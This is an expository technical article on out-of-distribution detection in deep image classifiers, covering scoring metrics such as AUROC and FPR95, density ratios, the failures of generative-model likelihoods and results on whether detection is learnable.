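# Out-of-distribution detection in deep networks: what the common methods estimate and why many reduce to the same quantities

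## The task, the terms and how detection is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding, for each input to a trained classifier, whether it comes from the same distribution as the training data. If it doesn't, the system can refuse the input or pass it to a person instead of returning a class label. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a user uploading a selfie to a food classifier. They date the term to 2017.

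Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). In the conference slides for *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues show how a standard CIFAR-10 classifier labels four out-of-distribution images. It labels two of them "bird", with 98.75% and 92.36% confidence, one "ship" with 98.82% and one "dog" with 99.47%. The standard classifier in their experiments gets 95.16% of CIFAR-10's test images right, so poor training does not explain these errors.

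### From an input to a decision

A deep classifier passes an image x through a stack of layers. The activations that feed the last layer form a vector, the features. The last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for K classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p̂(k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The K probabilities always add up to one, and none of them stands for "something else", so a food classifier has to label a selfie as some kind of food. The exponential also stretches differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets 67%, and doubling the logits raises that to 87%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence to this fast growth. When they fed random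 noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the predicted class received an average probability of 91%.

A detector adds a score s(x) and a threshold τ to the classifier. The score is a number that should be higher when the input looks more in-distribution. The system accepts x if s(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise. A detector of this kind does not change the classifier's predictions for accepted inputs.

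A detector can compute its score from the network's features, logits or softmax probabilities. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) observe in *ViM* that most detectors use only one of these, and that some outliers are easy to spot in the features but hard to spot in the logits, while for others it is the reverse. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. It can work despite examples like the 99.47% dog, because a detector only needs to rank inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average top probability of 72%, far too high for images that belong to none of its classes. But in about 95% of random pairs of a CIFAR-10 test image and a scene, the CIFAR-10 image scored higher.

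*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames detection as a hypothesis test on a single observation. The null hypothesis is that x came from the training distribution, and a low enough score rejects it. The alternative hypothesis is awkward because it covers a whole family of other distributions, and nobody knows in advance which of them will occur. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their slides, noting that detection is a binary decision but the developer has no training examples from the distribution the detector will later face.

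### In-distribution, out-distribution and the kinds of shift

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define the basic terms. The in-distribution (i in formulas) is the distribution that the training images come from. The out-distribution (o) is some other distribution, and test images come from a mixture of the two. These definitions allow the two distributions to overlap, and where they do, no detector can always be right.

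Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of out-of-distribution data in earlier work, so they proposed a stricter definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. They call a distribution out-of-distribution if regions holding any chosen share of its probability, short of all of it, hold none of the in-distribution's. In effect, the two do not overlap. Taken literally, this is too strong for their own purposes. A set of pencil sketches of dogs would be out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs, yet they count a dog whose appearance has changed as in-distribution as long as "dog" is one of the known classes. In practice, they separate the data by label, and the density condition has little effect.

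Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, they belong to new classes that the classifier has no label for, such as a photograph of an apple given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a dog is blurred or drawn. Yang and colleagues describe semantic shift as the mainstream target of detection, because developers usually want a classifier to still recognize a blurred dog. They allow exceptions, such as a medical classifier that may need to reject any input that differs from its training data, including images in an unfamiliar style.

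Papers disagree on whether to treat covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, and this changes what counts as an error. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) separates two aims. New-class detection treats every covariate-shifted image as in-distribution. Failure detection does so only if the classifier labels the image correctly, because a detector should not be penalized for rejecting an image the classifier would have got wrong. The choice matters because existing scores change under both kinds of shift. *ImageNet-OOD* reports even lower scores on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs of known classes, than on images with semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues use the term full-spectrum detection for tests that include covariate-shifted images the detector is supposed to accept.

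"Near" and "far" describe how much the outliers resemble the training classes. For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues give SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, as a far case and CIFAR-100 as a near one, since CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs of a hundred other kinds of thing. When they set the standard classifier's confidence threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, it also accepted 48% of the house numbers and 60% of the CIFAR-100 images. Near cases may also have the worst consequences. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an automated diagnosis system that confidently classifies a new disease as a known one.

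The labels "near" and "far" don't always mean the same thing. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far sets also look obviously different. Zhang and colleagues keep a content-based split for CIFAR. ImageNet's thousand classes make "similar" hard to define, so there they sort the test sets by how poorly existing detectors perform on them, which makes near outliers harder to detect than far ones by construction.

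Several neighbouring tasks share the motivation and much of the machinery.

- Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group and does not ask which class a normal input belongs to; Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that its training data may already contain some anomalies.
- Open-set recognition is essentially the same problem under another name (classify the known classes, reject the unknown ones), but its benchmarks usually split one dataset by class, and its tradition discourages extra training data.
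- Domain generalisation, the attempt to build classifiers that work on shifted data, asks for a correct label on the blurred dog where a detector might reject it.

Predicting whether a classifier will mislabel an in-distribution input is also a separate task, although Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score for it and for out-of-distribution detection.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector can make two errors, accepting an outlier and rejecting a legitimate input, and it can score well on a measure of one while often making the other. Zhang and colleagues formally define the goal of detection as minimising "open space risk", the share of accepted probability that comes from the out-distribution. A detector can reduce this risk to zero by accepting only a small part of the in-distribution where no outliers fall and rejecting everything else. Commonly used measures account for both errors.

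The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input x scores above a random out-of-distribution input z, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(s(x) > s(z)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(z))

Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three outliers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each in-distribution input with each outlier gives nine pairs. The in-distribution input scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.889. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

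The name comes from a second route to the same number. Lower the threshold step by step and record what the detector accepts:

| Accept scores of at least | Share of in-distribution inputs accepted | Share of outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the true positive rate (middle column) against the false positive rate (right-hand column) gives a curve with height 2/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest. The area under it is therefore 2/9 + 6/9 = 8/9.

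AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. With three in-distribution inputs, the detector must accept all three to reach 95%, so the threshold falls to 0.4. The detector then also accepts the outlier that scored 0.7, and FPR95 is 1/3.

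A detector can have a high AUROC and a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, scored images by the largest softmax probability and used cropped images from Tiny ImageNet as outliers. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the detector accepted 34.7% of the outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The two measures can also rank outlier sets differently. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 and the same score, cropped Tiny ImageNet images gave an AUROC of 82.0% and an FPR95 of 66.6%, while uniform random noise gave 84.1% and 98.2%. The noise was slightly easier to detect by AUROC but much harder by FPR95, because nearly all the noise images scored above the lowest-scoring 5% of CIFAR-100 images but below most of the others.

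AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how the score ranks inputs. Squaring all six scores in the worked example, for instance, leaves the same eight pairs correctly ordered. Two scores are equivalent when they give the same AUROC for every possible pair of in- and out-distributions. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. To show that equivalent scores must be related this way, the proof uses distributions that each contain a single input. The AUROC is then 1, ½ or 0, depending on whether the in-distribution input scores higher than, the same as or lower than the other input, so scores that agree on every such pair must rank all inputs the same way. Two detectors with quite different formulas can therefore be equivalent, in which case they also have the same FPR95.

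Throughout, "positive" means in-distribution. Liang and colleagues use this convention, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Zhang and colleagues and *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) count outliers as positive instead. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged. FPR95 does change, because under the opposite convention it is the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. If the outlier at 0.3 in the worked example scored 0.5 instead, FPR95 would be 2/3 under the convention used here and 1/3 under the other. FPR95 figures from papers that use different conventions are therefore not comparable.

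Neither measure depends on how common outliers are in the test data. This makes results easier to compare across test sets, but a good AUROC does not show what fraction of the rejected inputs would be outliers when outliers are rare. Some papers therefore also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which varies with the proportion of outliers and with the choice of positive class.

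### The families of methods and what they estimate

Detectors fall into four broad families. Output scores use the classifier's logits or softmax probabilities, such as the largest softmax probability, the largest logit or the energy (a smooth summary of all the logits). Feature scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, for instance by the distance to the nearest training examples or to a Gaussian fitted to each class. Density models estimate how probable each input is under the in-distribution, usually with a separate generative model. Methods in the fourth family train the network on example outliers, which are stand-in images from outside the known classes. Most output and feature scores are post-hoc, meaning they work on an already trained classifier without retraining. Some methods do not fit neatly into one family because they combine scores from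 several stages or retrain the classifier without real outliers.

Two quantities recur across these families. The in-distribution probability, p(i|x), is the chance that input x came from the training distribution, given a stated assumption about what other inputs there are and how often they occur. The class probability, p(y|x,i), is the chance that x belongs to class y if it is in-distribution; detectors use its value for the most likely class. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal solutions of several methods trained on example outliers amount to p(i|x) alone or to a combination of it with the top class probability. Post-hoc methods are linked to these quantities more loosely, through algebraic identities or modelling assumptions.

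An input can have a high in-distribution probability and a low top class probability, or the reverse. A CIFAR-10 photograph too blurred to tell a cat from a dog is an example of the first case. A sharp photograph of a wolf may be an example of the second, because "dog" is a confident choice if the image must belong to one of the ten classes. A standard classifier trains only on in-distribution data, so its ideal output is p(y|x,i), the class probabilities given that the input is in-distribution. The 99.47% for "dog" on the slide is an estimate of this kind, made for an image that is not in-distribution. Using the classifier's confidence as a detection score therefore assumes that inputs with a low in-distribution probability also tend to have a low top class probability.

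## What an ideal detector would estimate, and why input density is not enough

A detector does not need that assumption if it estimates the in-distribution probability directly, but this probability depends on the outliers as well as on the training data.

### The in-distribution probability and the density ratio

Suppose that a share p(i) of test inputs comes from the in-distribution, with density p(x|i), and the remaining share p(o) = 1 − p(i) comes from an out-distribution with density p(x|o). (A density is probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed one.) Test inputs then follow the mixture

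p(x) = p(x|i) p(i) + p(x|o) p(o)

and Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular x came from the in-distribution:

p(i|x) = p(x|i) p(i) / [p(x|i) p(i) + p(x|o) p(o)]

The classifier's training set provides information only about p(x|i), so the developer has to assume the other terms in the formula. The formula is also undefined for inputs that neither distribution can produce, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend assuming an out-distribution that covers the whole input space.

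The mixing rate turns out not to matter for ranking. Write r(x) = p(x|i) / p(x|o) for the density ratio and λ = p(o) / p(i) for the odds of meeting an outlier. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' rule by p(x|o) p(i) gives

p(i|x) = r(x) / (r(x) + λ)

which rises with r(x) for every positive λ. Take an input four times as dense under the in-distribution as under the out-distribution. Its in-distribution probability is 0.80 if half of all test inputs are outliers, above 0.99 if one in a hundred is, and 0.31 if nine in ten are. The probabilities move a long way, but an input with a ratio of five still ranks above it in all three cases.

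When the out-distribution is the assumed one, no score can beat the density ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that accepts every input with r(x) ≥ t accepts no more outliers than any other detector that accepts the same share of in-distribution inputs. Where only the other detector accepts, the ratio is below t, so each unit of in-distribution probability comes with more than 1/t units of outlier probability. Where only the first detector accepts, the ratio is at least t, so each unit comes with at most 1/t. These two regions have equal in-distribution probability, so the other detector accepts at least as many outliers overall.

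### The equivalence theorem

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores f and g are equivalent exactly when f = φ(g) for some strictly increasing function φ. Since p(i|x) is a strictly increasing function of r(x), these two scores are equivalent.

One half of the proof is immediate, because a strictly increasing φ preserves the order of every pair of inputs and every tie.

To prove the other half, we need to construct φ. We already know from distributions concentrated on single inputs that f and g must order every pair of inputs the same way, including ties. For each value a that g takes, we pick an input x̂ with g(x̂) = a and set φ(a) = f(x̂). The choice of x̂ doesn't matter, because inputs that tie under g also tie under f. The function φ is strictly increasing because f and g order inputs the same way.

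For the density ratio, φ(r) = r / (r + λ), with φ(∞) = 1 for inputs that the out-distribution cannot produce. In the notation of the theorem,

p(x|i) / p(x|o) ≅ p(x|i) / [p(x|i) + λ p(x|o)]

where ≅ means "is equivalent to". (The main text of the paper misprints the right-hand denominator; its appendix has this version.) The theorem covers all pairs of distributions at once. Two scores that are not equivalent can still tie on a particular benchmark, so equal results in a table are no proof of equivalence.

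### Estimating the ratio with a binary classifier

Nobody has to estimate either density to get the ratio. Train a network to tell in-distribution inputs from outliers, and let q(x) be the probability it gives to "in-distribution". Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, charges −log q(x) for an in-distribution input and −log(1 − q(x)) for an outlier. Averaged over the mixture, the loss at a given x is proportional to

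−p(i|x) log q − (1 − p(i|x)) log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p(i|x)/q = (1 − p(i|x))/(1 − q). The only solution is q = p(i|x), so the ideal binary classifier outputs the probability that x is in-distribution. Its log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), equal log r(x) − log λ, so training with a different proportion of outliers adds the same constant to every input's log-odds. A developer can therefore train on equal numbers of in-distribution inputs and outliers and still rank inputs correctly in a deployment where outliers are rare, though the threshold will need adjusting.

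All of this applies to the ideal solution, which a network approaches only with unlimited data and enough flexibility. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence to it can be arbitrarily slow and that each training method introduces its own biases. The loss also contains no term for inputs that appear in neither training set, so the network's output on those inputs depends on how it extrapolates.

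### What density alone amounts to

An older proposal is to fit a density model to the training inputs and reject any input with low density, which seems to avoid the out-distribution. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the proposal to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. The intuition is that a classifier is unreliable in sparse regions because it has seen too few examples there.

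Using input density as the score implicitly treats uniform noise as the out-distribution. If pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, uniform noise has density 1 everywhere, so p(x|i) is also the ratio of the in-distribution's density to the noise's. By the equivalence above, it ranks inputs exactly as p(x|i) / (p(x|i) + λ) does, which is the output of an ideal classifier trained to tell the in-distribution from uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues think this explains much of why density performs poorly as a detection score. A network that can distinguish photographs of ten classes from uniform noise has learned little that would help it detect photographs of an eleventh class.

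A one-dimensional example puts numbers on the loss. Let in-distribution inputs follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let outliers follow N(2,1). Density falls with distance from 0, so it ranks by −|x|. The logarithm of the density ratio is

log r(x) = −x²/2 + (x − 2)²/2 = 2 − 2x

so the ratio ranks by −x. The inputs −1 and 1 have the same density, 0.242. But the first is about 55 times as likely under the in-distribution as under the out-distribution, while the second is equally likely under both. With equal mixing, their in-distribution probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50.

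If x is drawn from the in-distribution and z from the out-distribution, the AUROC of the ratio is the probability that z > x. The difference z − x is normal with mean 2 and variance 2, so this probability is 0.921. The AUROC of density is the probability that |x| < |z|, which is equivalent to (z − x)(z + x) > 0. The sum z + x is also normal with mean 2 and variance 2, and it is independent of the difference, so the two factors have the same sign with probability 0.9214² + 0.0786² = 0.855. The FPR95, which is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, is 48% for density and 36% for the ratio.

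*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pair of distributions to show that a better density model can be a worse detector. If a developer fits a model N(μ,1) to the in-distribution and scores inputs by its density, the best fit is μ = 0, but the best detector has μ = −∞. This is because a model centred far to the left gives lower density as x increases, which ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. Even μ = −2, which fits the data badly, gets an AUROC of 0.921.

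The example puts density at a slight disadvantage because the outliers are known to lie on the right. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, the model with μ = −∞ would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the density of N(0,1) would still get 0.855. If outliers came from the two sides equally often, the density ratio would be e² / cosh(2x), which falls with |x| just as density does, so density would be the best possible score. Density is a reasonable choice when we don't know where outliers lie, at least in one dimension and in these coordinates.

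The coordinates matter because density is probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates stretches volume by different amounts in different places. If y is a smooth, invertible function of x, then

p(y|i) = p(x|i) / |dy/dx|

and the same factor divides p(x|o). It cancels in the ratio, as Li and colleagues point out, but it stays in the density. Take the normal example again and record each input as y = eˣ. The in-distribution density of y, written in terms of x, is proportional to exp(−(x + 1)²/2), so ranking by density now means ranking by closeness to −1, and the AUROC rises from 0.855 to 0.919. Record it as y = e⁻ˣ and density ranks by closeness to +1, halfway between the two distributions. The AUROC is then exactly 0.5. The inputs carry the same information in all three cases, and the density ratio gets 0.921 every time. Images raise the same problem, since software can store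 brightness on a linear or a logarithmic scale, and neither is the correct one for deciding what is an outlier.

### Generative models as detectors

Deep generative models made it possible to test density on real images. Nalisnick and colleagues tried three kinds. PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image to a short code and computes a bound on its likelihood. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that maps an image to a vector z with a simple distribution, and it computes the density exactly through the change-of-coordinates rule:

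log p(x) = log p(z) + log |∂f/∂x|, with z = f(x)

where the last term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches space around x.

Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density divided by its number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN's house numbers. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigns a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. In histograms, the entire SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few unusual images did not cause the gap. Glow trained on FashionMNIST likewise averaged 1.833 on handwritten digits and 2.958 on clothing. For both pairs of datasets, PixelCNN and the VAE also assigned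 higher likelihood to the one they were not trained on. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

The volume term was not the only cause of SVHN's higher likelihood. It more than offset the latent density p(z), which was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained models barely changed the result, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training.

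Their explanation rests on variance. Expand log p(x) to second order around the mean of the data, and assume that the two datasets share that mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The difference in average log-likelihood is then approximately

½ Tr[H (Σ_o − Σ_i)]

where Σ_o and Σ_i are the covariance matrices of the two datasets and H is the curvature of the log-density at the mean. For the constant-volume flow with a normal latent distribution, the curvature contributes a negative factor whatever the network's weights, so a dataset with less variance gets a higher likelihood. SVHN's variances, summed over the pixels of each colour channel, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They checked the idea by greying images, which shrinks the variance, and the likelihood of both datasets went up. Constant images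 did best of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge, and the derivation does not cover the ordinary Glow model. The greying test does more to support the explanation than the algebra.

Suppose an in-distribution input consists of 3,072 independent normal values with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers have the same form but with variance 0.8. The in-distribution density falls as the sum of squares, ‖x‖², grows. This sum is near 3,072 for in-distribution inputs and near 2,458 for outliers, with a standard deviation below 80 in each group, so virtually every outlier has a higher density than virtually every in-distribution input. Better modelling would not help, because the density here is exact. The ratio of in-distribution density to outlier density increases with ‖x‖², so it ranks inputs in the opposite order and separates the two groups almost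 perfectly.

Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared several density scores on a wider range of outliers, using CIFAR-10 without its class labels as the in-distribution data. They included a binary classifier trained to separate this data from uniform noise, because in theory it should rank inputs in the same order as density does. The table gives AUROC in percent. The last column shows results for a likelihood ratio, one of the fixes discussed below.

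| Outliers | PixelCNN++ likelihood | VAE likelihood | Classifier against uniform noise | PixelCNN++ likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 7.14 | 20.98 | 71.22 | 12.57 |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 89.02 | 83.03 | 34.67 | 88.85 |
| CelebA (faces) | 57.77 | 48.05 | 35.07 | 58.26 |
| Smoothed noise | 77.93 | 91.67 | 47.13 | 89.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.96 | 51.32 | 47.32 | 53.60 |
| OpenImages (varied photographs) | 70.52 | 55.62 | 44.70 | 74.50 |
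| 80 Million Tiny Images | 43.99 | 55.09 | 41.17 | 40.87 |
| Uniform noise | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The density model PixelCNN++ separates uniform noise perfectly but gets the house numbers in SVHN wrong 93% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which is closer to CIFAR-10, all the scores are close to guessing. In the same paper, the largest softmax probability of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which does not model density, gets 93.5% on SVHN and 89.6% on CIFAR-100.

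The classifier trained against uniform noise agrees with the density models on the noise and on almost nothing else. Its training loss fell nearly to zero within a few epochs, and because uniform noise essentially never produces anything like a photograph, training did not constrain its output on other photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the results on real images are artifacts of random fluctuation. That seems right for the classifier but less plausible for the likelihoods on SVHN, where PixelCNN, Glow and VAEs all err in the direction that the variance argument predicts.

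The 7.14% may reflect a modelling error rather than a flaw in density as a score. If the process that produced CIFAR-10 could never have produced a house number, then the true density p(x|i) is zero at every house number, and both the true density and the ideal classifier against uniform noise would be perfect detectors. But density can also fail without modelling error, as the exact density does in the toy example with variance 0.8. Which explanation fits real images depends on whether natural image distributions overlap, and nobody can check that directly. Nalisnick and colleagues left the question open, suggesting that high-dimensional likelihoods may have a fundamental limitation while also calling for models with better built-in assumptions.

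Li and colleagues tested whether better models detect outliers better, as might be expected if modelling error were the whole problem. They trained RealNVP flows (a forerunner of Glow) of different sizes on CelebA faces and used CIFAR-10 as outliers. The flows with better likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. When they fitted normal distributions to a classifier's features, detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse. A Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, also failed when they used its training loss as the score. These results are evidence against the idea that progress in generative modelling will fix likelihood-based detection by itself. They don't quite settle whether modelling error is the whole problem, because likelihood on held-out faces measures only how well a model fits faces, and it can improve while the model's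 density elsewhere stays as wrong as before.

Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should estimate the probability that an input is out-of-distribution, which they write as p(x|OOD) / p(x) up to a constant. Their p(x) sometimes means the in-distribution density, although Bayes' rule requires the density of the mixture of in- and out-of-distribution inputs. Using either density gives the same ranking of inputs.

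### Likelihood ratios, complexity and typicality

One fix is to estimate the missing denominator with a second generative model. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues proposed training this model on "background" images, made by randomly changing some pixels of the training images, and scoring inputs by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. They hoped that low-level properties such as smoothness would affect both likelihoods equally and cancel in the ratio, so that the score would depend on the image's content. With ideal models, the score is equivalent to that of a binary classifier between the training images and their altered copies.

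Ren and colleagues reported an AUROC of 93.1% for their likelihood ratio on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Bitterwolf and colleagues got 12.57% when they ran the published code with the published settings, which change 10% of the pixels. They also cite 26.5% for a version based on VAEs. The failed reproduction suggests that the method is fragile, though it doesn't show that the original number was wrong. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, the ratio averages 59.7% over the seven outlier sets other than uniform noise, compared with 57.0% for the plain PixelCNN++ likelihood and 52.9% for a binary classifier trained on the same altered copies. The gain may be small because, in theory, a ratio is the best score only for the out-distribution in its denominator, and a CIFAR-10 photograph with a tenth of its pixels scrambled is a poor substitute for a face or a house number.

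Joan Serrà and colleagues, also in 2019, started from the observation that generative models favour simple images. They correct for this by compressing each image with an ordinary lossless compressor and adding its compressed length L(x), in bits, to its log-likelihood:

s(x) = log₂ p(x|i) + L(x)

A blank image has a high likelihood but compresses to almost nothing, so the second term adds little to its score. This score is another density ratio. A code that uses L(x) bits for an image corresponds to a distribution that gives the image a probability of about 2^(−L(x)), so adding L(x) to the log-likelihood amounts to dividing the likelihood by that probability. The compressor therefore serves as the out-distribution. It is a more plausible model of images in general than uniform noise, since it favours images whose neighbouring pixels are similar, but it doesn't represent objects. The correction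 addresses the bias towards simple images, but it offers no obvious help in distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, because their photographs are about equally complex.

Likelihood regret, a score for VAEs, can fix detection on some out-of-distribution inputs while worsening it on others. It measures how much an input's likelihood would rise if the encoder were tuned to that input alone. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, it raised the VAE's AUROC from 21.0% to 87.4% on SVHN but lowered it from 83.0% to 35.7% on classrooms and from 91.7% to 14.8% on smoothed noise.

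A typicality test still uses the input density, but it rejects an input whose log-likelihood is far from the average in either direction. In the toy example with 3,072 normal values, density is highest at the vector of zeros, but a random draw practically never lands near it because the region around it has so little volume. Typical draws have a sum of squares near 3,072. The test would therefore reject the outliers with variance 0.8, and it would also reject blank images.

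Li and colleagues object that different notions of typicality lead to quite different detectors, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary. A typicality test also depends on the choice of coordinates, as density does, and it cannot detect outliers whose likelihoods have the same distribution as those of in-distribution inputs. For example, suppose in-distribution inputs are drawn from N(0,1) and outliers are the absolute values of such draws. The in-distribution density depends only on |x|, which has the same distribution in both groups, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test does better than chance. The density ratio achieves an AUROC of 0.75 because only in-distribution inputs can be negative.

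Scores other than likelihood have the same problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* restates a 2021 result of Lily Zhang and colleagues that, for any single score that gives many inputs the same value, another distribution has exactly the same distribution of scores as the in-distribution. It is constructed by shifting probability between inputs with tied scores, so a test based on the score rejects its inputs no more often than legitimate ones. *Beyond Binary* extends the result to pairs of out-distributions that the score cannot distinguish, and uses it to argue for computing many statistics at different noise levels of a diffusion model. The resulting detector matches or beats existing ones in the paper's experiments, so a diffusion model can be useful for detection even though its raw loss is not. The same construction also works against a fixed list of statistics, provided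 some inputs still tie on all of them. The problem comes from fixing the score before knowing the out-distribution, since the density ratio is the only statistic needed when the out-distribution is known.

### What can be learned without outliers

If the best score depends on the out-distribution, could any method learn to detect outliers from in-distribution samples alone? Zhen Fang and colleagues addressed this question in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) using PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which describes how many samples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

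Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set the problem up as follows. The learner knows a collection of possible pairs of in- and out-distributions, but not which pair it faces. It draws samples from the in-distribution, ignores class labels and must return a rule that accepts or rejects each input. If a share α of test inputs are outliers, the risk of the rule is

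risk = (1 − α) × (share of in-distribution inputs rejected) + α × (share of outliers accepted)

Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, a fixed number of samples is enough for every pair in the collection. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner may take as many samples as the particular distribution requires, but must eventually stop.

No rule can achieve zero risk when the distributions overlap. A perfect rule does exist when their supports are disjoint, meaning that no region belongs to both, but the 2022 paper proves that detection is still not uniformly learnable over all such pairs if the learner chooses from a class of rules with finite VC dimension. (The VC dimension measures a class's flexibility by the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way.) Garov and Chaudhuri prove the stronger result that detection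 is not non-uniformly learnable either, even if the learner can use any rule.

Any finite sample leaves gaps, and outliers may lie in any of them, however close to the training points. A learner that rejects inputs in the gaps may reject most in-distribution inputs, while one that accepts them may accept every outlier. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no method can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of outliers, for all disjoint pairs of in-distribution and outlier distributions. If one input in ten is an outlier, this bound is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 risk of accepting everything.

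They also disprove a conjecture from Fang and colleagues' 2022 paper that detection is uniformly learnable if some rule in the class is perfect and the class is simple enough to learn from labelled inliers and outliers. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The class has VC dimension 1, so it can be learned from such examples, but a learner that sees no outliers cannot tell which number to exclude.

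Learning becomes possible once the collection of pairs is restricted. Garov and Chaudhuri's main results, all for disjoint supports, are these:

| Further assumption | Learnable with unlimited sampling? | Learnable with a fixed number of samples? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Outliers lie more than a known distance τ away | Yes | If the in-distribution has bounded size |
| One of the two densities is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | If the in-distribution has bounded size |
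| The in-distribution fills a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Convex region, and the in-distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with bounded size |

If outliers are known to lie more than a distance τ from the in-distribution data, the learner can accept only inputs within τ of a training sample. This rejects every outlier and, with enough samples, accepts nearly all in-distribution inputs. The 2022 paper already had a positive result of this kind, but only for a bounded input space.

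Outliers can be allowed closer to the in-distribution if one of the two densities is smooth. The smoothness condition, Hölder continuity, limits how fast a density can change: |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖^γ for known constants C and γ. If the outlier density is smooth, it can only rise gradually from zero at the edge of the in-distribution, so small balls around the training samples contain few outliers. If the in-distribution density is smooth, the learner can estimate it and accept the regions where it is high enough. In this second case, thresholding the density provably works, provided that the supports are disjoint and the density estimate is accurate wherever outliers may appear. The Glow and PixelCNN results give little reason to expect such accuracy for images.

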